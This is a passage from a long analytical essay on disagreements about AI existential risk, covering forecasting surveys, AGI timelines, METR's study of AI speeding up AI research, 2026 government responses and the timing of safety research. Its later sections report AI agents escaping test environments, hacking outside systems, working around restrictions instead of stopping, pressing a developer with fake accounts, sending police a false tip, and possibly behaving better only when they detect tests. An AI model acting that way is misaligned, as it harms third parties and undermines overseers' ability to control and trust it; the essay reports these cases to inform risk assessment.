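- Can a large number of good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable? (Cause and effect)
- Does the historical pattern of countermeasures apply to dangers from which nobody can recover? (A fact)

The other four disagreements would disappear if LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on the first. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable, so the models' analysis showed no clash of values.

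That conclusion oversimplifies slightly. LeCun says the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy says nobody can guarantee safety for ever, and a person could believe both. Whether "manageable" is good enough depends on how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for the benefits of AI, which is a question of values. The third root is also closer to a forecast than a fact, because history shows which countermeasures people have found before, but not whether they will find one for superintelligence.

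The table below shows the overall results for existential risk. The last column is useful for comparison because people are likely to disagree more often about the kinds of claim they make most often. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the others.

| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
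| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Forecasts and causal claims together make up about two thirds of the roots of disagreement. The guests talked about current facts more than anything else but disagreed about them relatively rarely. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Ten speakers on the optimistic side argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. Some of the interviews are eight years old, and that argument has become less plausible since then.

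The method can detect disagreements about values, so the low figure for them isn't simply a blind spot. When Koçak and colleagues applied it to the debate about AI companions, values accounted for about a third of the disagreements. One guest in that debate accepted that chatbots made people less lonely but didn't think an artificial friend could provide what matters in friendship. The sample was small, though, and the difference from chance was not statistically significant.

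The study is also limited by its sample, since guests on one technical podcast aren't typical of everyone who influences AI policy. Speakers left more than 40 percent of their value claims unsaid, so the models had to infer them. Two people checked the extracted arguments for thirty of the speakers, but the method records only the reasons people give, which may not be why they hold their views.

The study's most important limit for policy is that it compares views about how dangerous AI is, not about what to do. Two people with the same forecast can still disagree about whether future generations count, or about how to weigh the risk of extinction against the lives that AI could save. Counting future generations almost doubled the best amount to spend in Jones's model. Values probably matter more in policy choices like these than the 11 percent figure suggests.

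### The same AI, different consequences

Economists also disagree about what capable AI would do, even when told how capable to assume it is. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey covered growth, jobs and inequality, but not extinction.

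The participants gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economy under each. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Under it, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3 percent. Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected 2.5 percent and the median AI expert expected 3 percent.

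Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people make different economic forecasts because they expect the same AI to have different effects, rather than because they expect different AI. They found that 94.9 percent of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 occurred within scenarios, and only about 5 percent between them. An earlier analysis by Cunningham had favoured the explanation that people expect different AI.

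The 94.9 percent figure includes each economist's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between economists, so it doesn't mean that 95 percent of the disagreement is about the effects of AI. Economists may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. For example, an economist who expects 3.5 percent growth when machines outdo people at most tasks may be assuming that laws and habits will keep those machines out of most workplaces.

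The institute's 2023 participants similarly agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100 but disagreed about whether it would be deadly. However, pace mattered more in their dispute than in the economic one, because the two groups' dates for AI displacing humans were four centuries apart. The economic result therefore doesn't necessarily apply to extinction.

In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists predicted that a federal job guarantee would bring more people into work than any of the other five policies, yet only 13.7 percent of them supported it, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. Their answers show that people can expect a policy to achieve its main aim and still oppose it, for example because of its cost or because they distrust government programmes. The survey also found that 55.8 percent of economists supported a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4 percent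 of GDP a year, or about $120 billion, on speeding AI up. That is slightly more than the sum Jones called easy to justify for making AI safer. The survey did not ask about safety spending, so it does not show whether the same economists would support that too.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Many people who worry about AI suspect that sceptics haven't read the relevant research. The best evidence for this comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics.

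Field asked respondents how well they knew four terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the name for Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources and resist shutdown. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term at least fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of everyone else.

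Field describes two clusters of beliefs among experts. Some see AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, and others see it as an agent that may become uncontrollable. The first group knew less about safety research and wanted AGI sooner. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The survey gives only weak support for this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. It is also unclear which causes which, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The correlation also includes safety researchers, who know these terms because of their jobs. There seem to have been only seven of them, since every average that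 Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh.

Field also tested whether reading would change anyone's mind, using short excerpts from three warnings about technology and, for comparison, an ordinary news article about AI. None had a clear effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the institute's project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, learned to summarise the case for concern, and ended with an estimate of 0.12 percent. Some AI researchers may dismiss the danger because they know little about it, but ignorance doesn't explain the disagreement among well-informed people.

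Field's respondents agreed more than the two clusters suggest. While 43 percent thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Like some of the institute's sceptics, they think that people exaggerate the danger but that it still deserves attention.

### Interest, funding and identity

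People on each side often attribute the other side's beliefs to self-interest. Sceptics point out that a few rich donors fund much of the research on AI risk, and that researchers who concluded the risk was tiny would undermine the case for their own jobs. People who are worried about AI risk reply that many sceptics work for companies that would lose money if governments restricted AI. Both accusations are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

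The funding of the worried side is concentrated. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder with published figures, also paid for the institute's 2023 project and for the economic survey by Karger and colleagues. A fellowship programme in Cambridge funded Field's survey and supplied most of the safety researchers in it. Social ties are strong too. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI risk as a priority.

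None of this shows that money or friends made anyone worried, because people who already fear AI are more likely to apply for safety jobs, and donors who fear it are more likely to fund those jobs. In 2023, the funder also paid for sceptics to study the case for concern, and they were not persuaded, which was not an especially convenient result for the funder.

Field's figures only loosely fit the theory that industry money makes people sceptical of AI risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in industry gave an average of 3.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Academics have less at stake in AI companies' profits, yet they were nearly as sceptical as people in industry. The industry group was also the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time.

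A company's interests alone don't predict whether its leaders will publicly warn about AI risk. The heads of several AI companies signed the statement on extinction and Meta's leaders did not, although all these companies sell AI. Critics can say that the first group wanted publicity and the second wanted to avoid regulation, but this uses companies' interests to explain both signing and not signing.

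There is better evidence that people listen mainly to their own side. The institute asked how participants would react if at least three of five prominent alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. This was one of the most informative questions for the concerned group, but the median sceptic would not have changed their forecast. Sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried, which mattered much less to the concerned group.

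This could be loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think people more likely treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that new evidence has appeared. Both explanations predict the same answers to these questions, but researchers could separate them by giving people the same new evidence and varying who appears to endorse it.

To test the effect of money, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and see whether their forecasts change when they move to a new employer or funder. None of these studies did that. Some people have changed their positions for other reasons, including Dean Ball, who switched his position on California's AI safety bills, and the concerned participants who became less worried when governments began to act.

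Koçak and colleagues warn that the dispute could still become a conflict of identities, in which people defend a forecast because their side holds it. Field observes that some online arguments have already become tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Such group loyalty would be a reason to put less trust in unsupported opinions, like a bare probability of doom, and more in claims that an outsider can check, but it wouldn't determine whether a forecast was right.

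## Whether danger will come with warning and be acted on in time

If AI becomes visibly dangerous long before it can cause an existential catastrophe, and people respond to what they see, society needs to make little special effort now. A few specialists can keep watch, and everyone else can act when trouble appears. This works only if the first clear warning comes early enough for people to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out before AI can cause such a catastrophe.

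Whether there is enough time to respond to a warning depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive, how suddenly they become dangerous, and how well companies and governments react. A government that responds slowly can still act in time if dangerous systems are thirty years away, but not if they are two years away.

### How soon

The broadest recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on the market and cost at most five times as much as human labour.

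According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year is 2047. Including the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the experts' chances are roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065.

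AI could become dangerous before it meets this definition of AGI. An AI that was better than any human at hacking and AI research would still not qualify if it were a mediocre architect or cost six times as much as the people it replaced.

By early May 2026, AI had nearly reached a level of ability that the panel expected at the end of the year. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a software task can be, in human working time, before the model's success rate falls to a set level. The institute asked what the longest time horizon would be at the end of 2026, at an 80 percent success rate. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

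The median expert also expected the time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR's original chart showed the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the time horizon would grow from three hours to eight in less than six months.

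These time horizon figures are open to question. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked them to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in time horizons exaggerated the improvement in ability, but leading models are now well past that range.

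The more important evidence concerns how much AI is speeding up its own development. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys. According to Lorica's summary of the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

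The estimate is shaky, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

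The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its forecasts a great deal. In August, it thought that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

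The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November. That is a reason to take the news seriously, but also to distrust the model, which they then used for some of the new dates. They checked the model against simpler extrapolations, which mostly pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several of these rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's report about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If the true figure is 1.4 rather than 2, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

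AI also remains worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made most progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model immediately. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to train, because the result may take months to appear and people may still disagree about it. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for a clear signal.

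Many people outside AI research also expect superintelligence soon. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, including former under secretaries and retired generals. Most expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after, according to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many others remain sceptical.

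The expert panel answered before METR's report came out, so its next forecasts may predict earlier dates. A plan for handling AI has to work even if dangerous systems arrive within a few years, because nobody can rule that out. The panel's forecasts are the best available support for the slower view, but even the panel put the chance of AGI within 13 years at about one in five.

### How suddenly

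Advanced AI could arrive soon without arriving suddenly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence (an "intelligence explosion"). He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that automation is near, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

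The explosion would depend on a loop. More capable AI does more research work, this adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces more capable AI. Davidson examines each link:

- **From capability to research work.** A moderate gain in capability recently produced a large gain in useful work, so this link is much stronger than he had thought.
- **From research work to total effort.** Researchers also need computers for experiments, and some economists argue that extra labour can't speed up progress much unless computing power speeds up too. At Anthropic only labour did, yet progress roughly doubled. Davidson thinks this refutes the strong form of the argument, but a shortage of computing power could still slow things down later.
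- **From total effort to capability.** Progress itself seems to have become a little easier, for instance because of reinforcement learning.

A made-up example shows why the strength of the loop matters. If the first improvement takes six months and each later one takes 30 percent less time than the one before, the second takes 4.2 months, the third takes 2.9, and the whole endless series would fit into 20 months. Physical limits would stop it at some point, but people would have very little time to react. If the loop is weaker and automation only doubles or triples the pace, an improvement comes every two or three months and the pace then levels off.

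Some delays in AI development make the milder outcome more likely. For example, a better training method makes AI more capable only once a company has trained a new model with it. When the AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely in the forecast. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

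Davidson expects progress to become two to three times faster even without an explosion, and thinks society couldn't handle that either. If a law then took 18 months to come into force, that time would bring as much progress as three to four and a half years did before. The law would be out of date even if Hanson is right that innovation rarely comes in big jumps.

### Whether a smaller disaster will come first

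Many people who are relaxed about existential risk expect a smaller disaster to come first and frighten everyone into action. In a survey in May and June 2026, the expert panel forecast two kinds of event relevant to this expectation, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines by the damage they cause.

The larger kind is a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The median expert's forecast depends heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030. Slow progress means that AI is still only a capable assistant by then, while rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

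| Catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These forecasts show that the experts link faster progress with greater danger. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel explained that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. In the rapid case, the median expert attributes about two thirds of the risk of a disaster on this scale this century to AI, compared with about 30 percent in the slow case. People could recover from most such disasters, so these aren't forecasts of existential catastrophe.

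The smaller kind of event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and members of the public gave 35 percent. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

The experts considered a harmful but limited event by 2050 more than ten times as likely as a catastrophe, even if AI progress is rapid. This supports the hope that a warning will come first. Some panel members also expected such events to lead to protective rules before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

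Timing weakens this hope. If a smaller event does happen, the experts give a 50 percent chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25 percent chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these by the 62 percent chance that it happens at all gives about 31 percent by 2035 and 15 percent by 2031. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a superhuman AI researcher will most likely exist before anything has gone badly wrong in public, though harm would presumably also come sooner if AI improved that fast.

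The institute didn't ask how likely a smaller event would be in the futures that end in catastrophe, which is the probability that matters here. A future in which clumsy AI systems cause visible accidents may be safer than one in which capable systems avoid detection. The kind of accident also matters. If AI mismanaged a power grid, governments would probably respond with rules about power grids, which might do little to stop a system pursuing its own goals.

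Some harm will also grow gradually, without any single event that serves as a warning. Losses from online crime reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, to nearly $21 billion. The median expert expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

### The warning signs of 2026

The clearest warnings so far came from AI agents that acted on other people's computers without permission. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened shortly after the Institute for Security and Technology closed its survey on July 15. METR has since investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In another incident, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal.

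Anthropic reported similar trouble in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable".

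Companies also set their own thresholds, which are supposed to give warning of danger. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A threshold gives little warning if reviewers with extensive private data can't tell whether it has been crossed.

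### What governments did

The fastest official action of the year came before the Hugging Face incident. On June 12, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the extension unprecedented.

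The order lasted 18 days. The department withdrew it on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The government cited national security but gave Anthropic no specific details of its concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). It also hadn't published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

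The order shows that a government can stop a leading model overnight if it already has the legal power to do so. It is poor evidence about how governments would handle loss of control, because it treated users differently by nationality. That makes sense against foreign spies or criminals, but a misaligned system is just as dangerous when Americans run it.

On September 29, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On December 3, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January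 31, 2027.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they demand:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
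- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

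Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the law exempts research. If they are right, the law doesn't cover AI systems during testing, which is when these agents escaped.

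### Two readings of the same year

Someone who expects society to react adequately has a decent case. The warnings came early and did little damage, as people who want to wait had hoped. Companies disclosed embarrassing failures, and outside investigators examined one of them. Officials acted faster than forecasters would have guessed. The median expert on the panel gave a 25 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50 percent chance by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the Commerce Department issued its order, which came close to meeting that description but didn't count because the models had already been released.

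The counterargument is that very little of this activity binds anyone. More than four months after the Hugging Face incident, the American response to escaping agents is voluntary promises and unpassed bills, and the European response is an investigation that hasn't begun. The measure with real force was gone before the incident. AI development didn't noticeably slow either, apart from Anthropic's six-week training delay, which Amodei said no incident had prompted.

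The response has been weak even though many of the people who make these decisions or advise on them were already worried. More than half of the national security practitioners surveyed put the risk of a catastrophe from loss of control at or above the level they consider acceptable, and they answered before the Hugging Face incident. If their concern changed little, another warning might not change much either, unless it were bad enough to move voters. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who commented on the survey, called Congress unusually slow and suggested looking for what the executive can do with powers it already has, an approach that can lead to measures like the June order.

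Whether this response looks fast enough depends on when a person expects AGI. An accord, three serious bills and a European investigation within a year is quick by the standards of car safety or nuclear power, and if AGI is 25 years away, governments have plenty of time to turn them into working rules. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after it, even if Congress passed the bill tomorrow. The 2026 response therefore won't reconcile people who disagree about timing. But it is evidence against the combined view that such AI will arrive within a couple of years and that governments will manage it without preparing now.

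### What to look for next

The first useful evidence will come within weeks. If the six companies hire auditors by December 31, and those auditors see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report, voluntary commitments will look more substantial. It would be better still if a company postponed a model because an auditor objected. If companies miss the deadline or show auditors only what they choose to publish, that would support the pessimists.

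In 2027, it will matter whether Congress passes any of the three proposals and how soon the rules take effect. The European investigations will show whether the AI Act applies to systems that escape during testing. It would be particularly encouraging if a company announced that a model had crossed one of its warning thresholds and then held back. If companies instead rewrite their thresholds as models approach them, nobody should rely on thresholds to give warning.

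People who expect an adequate reaction to danger should predict that the developer will notice the next escape by an AI agent within hours or days, tell those affected and fix the cause. Another two-month delay would be evidence against their view, and so would a more capable agent repeating a failure that the companies said they had fixed.

Repeating METR's study would provide the most useful evidence on timing and suddenness. If it found that Anthropic's pace had settled at one and a half to two times the old rate, and METR's staff still had no use for tests designed by AI, a slower and more gradual future would look more likely. A pace above three times the old rate, with computing power growing no faster than before, would be strong evidence for the loop that Davidson describes. Lifland and colleagues' forecast will have failed if AI companies still need their human researchers at the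 end of 2027 and no deliberate slowdown explains why.

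## Whether research done now would reduce the danger

Safety research can fail to make anyone safer in two ways. The problem may be too hard to solve with any feasible amount of work, or researchers may solve it for today's models but find that the solution stops working on the more capable systems people are worried about. For example, engineers might need only a week to stop a chatbot flattering its users by rewarding it for disagreeing with them, but this fix might be useless on a later system that has learned to disagree only when someone is checking. A general method for keeping any learning system honest might take thirty years to find, but then work on every such system.

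Hanson argued for waiting mostly because he doubted that early research would carry over to the dangerous systems, since he didn't think anyone in 2019 could study the right kind of system. Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can control a superintelligence is entirely about the difficulty of the problem. Extra money helps with difficulty, up to a point, but does little to make research carry over. That depends mostly on how closely the systems in the laboratory resemble the dangerous ones, and therefore on when people do the research.

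### When to do the work

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good. He began with what he called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant dangers clearly. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may turn out to have picked the wrong risk, the wrong part of the right risk, or a problem that ordinary AI researchers were going to fix anyway. People who wait also get better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

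Some kinds of work, however, are more useful when done early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, finding out early prevents more wasted effort than finding out late (Ord calls this course setting). People who train at the start of their careers can use their skills for longer. Early recruits can also recruit others. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, provided the movement didn't grow so fast that it changed its values or fell apart.

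Ord also mentions serial depth, meaning that some stages of research can't begin until earlier ones are finished, just as a builder can't put up the tenth storey before the ninth. Research with many such stages has to start early, because hiring more people won't shorten it. He was least sure about this argument, since the examples he knew from business needed a couple of years at most.

Ord advised spending the next decade mainly on steering, training and recruiting, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, or give the subject enough academic standing to attract people. This advice assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years off. Ord based that estimate on a survey of experts, which gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and 2050 among the most prominent researchers.

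But nobody knows when AI will arrive, and early arrival deserves extra weight because people will have done less work by then. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to quantify this. Using numbers he requested from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, he compared an extra unit of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon", so by about 2035) with one aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later").

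| Comparison | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| How well aimed today's work is at the soon problem, relative to the later one | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the later problem will receive, relative to the soon one | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work people have already done on the later problem, relative to the soon one | 3 | 1–10 |

In his simpler model, the relative value of work on the soon problem is the product of the first three rows. Using the medians, that is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so work that assumes AI comes soon is worth about three times as much, even though his colleagues thought early arrival much less likely. In a second model, work attracts more work, so adding 1 percent to a field's output today leaves the total 1 percent higher from then on. Only the first and last rows matter in this model. The ratio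 is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two. He concluded that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude. That holds for the medians, but the individual guesses vary widely. In the first model, multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153.

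### The same theory in 2026

Much of the nearsightedness Ord described twelve years ago has gone, because researchers can now study logs of misbehaving agents instead of guessing what one would look like. LeCun may still be right that language models are a dead end, in which case much of what researchers learn from them will go to waste. But that worry and the worry about short timelines partly offset each other. If dangerous systems arrive within two or three years, they will almost certainly be developed from today's models, since nobody will have time to invent and scale up something else. If they arrive in 2050, they may be nothing like today's models, but researchers will have had time to start again.

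Recruiting looks much worse on a short timeline. A field that grows by 20 percent a year is only 1.7 times larger after three years but about 95 times larger after 25, which is close to Ord's hundredfold return. Someone who accepts the expert panel's median of 2050 for AGI should therefore put a good deal of effort into recruiting and training, while someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast should put nearly all of it into direct research. Anyone unsure which forecast is right has reason to do both.

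Serial depth, the number of research stages that must be done one after another, has become more important than Ord expected. A couple of years mattered little when he had 25 to work with, but it could now be all the time available. A line of research with five consecutive six-month stages, begun today, can't finish before the middle of 2029, however much funding it gets. A slowdown would give such work more time, which extra funding can't do.

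### What the methods have achieved

The strongest evidence of real progress in aligning models begins with a test that went badly. The UK AI Security Institute set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

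Newer models have done much better. Help Net Security reported in November on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment with some of its barriers removed. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The drop suggests that developers can train out most of a bad behavior within months of seeing it.

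The newer models may instead have become better at detecting tests. XenoSpectrum reports that by October, Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether better training or awareness of being evaluated explained the improvement since. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already warned that a model's awareness of tests could weaken their results. Suspicion of being tested appears more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models.

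A model that treats every situation as a possible test may behave well in all of them, including when it works for a real customer. But if it can reliably distinguish tests from real use, researchers learn only how it behaves in tests. That would be the failure to carry over that Hanson worried about, but it could happen with the same model once it is deployed, not only with a later system of a different design.

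Developers have also become better at finding misbehaviour after the fact, though they were not good at it to begin with. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. The search missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

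No team of people could have read all that, so this is a real gain. But seven months is a long time for a break-in to go unnoticed, and a scan that uses Claude to check Claude may miss the same problems as the model it checks.

People also disagree about what kind of failure these were. In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate whose complaints appear in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), objects that Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. If misconfiguration were the only cause, better configuration would fix the problem. That explanation fits the UK case poorly, because the institute had deliberately turned on internet access.

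### Why the risk is low for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in February. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as a best guess, mainly because the models of July 2026 weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

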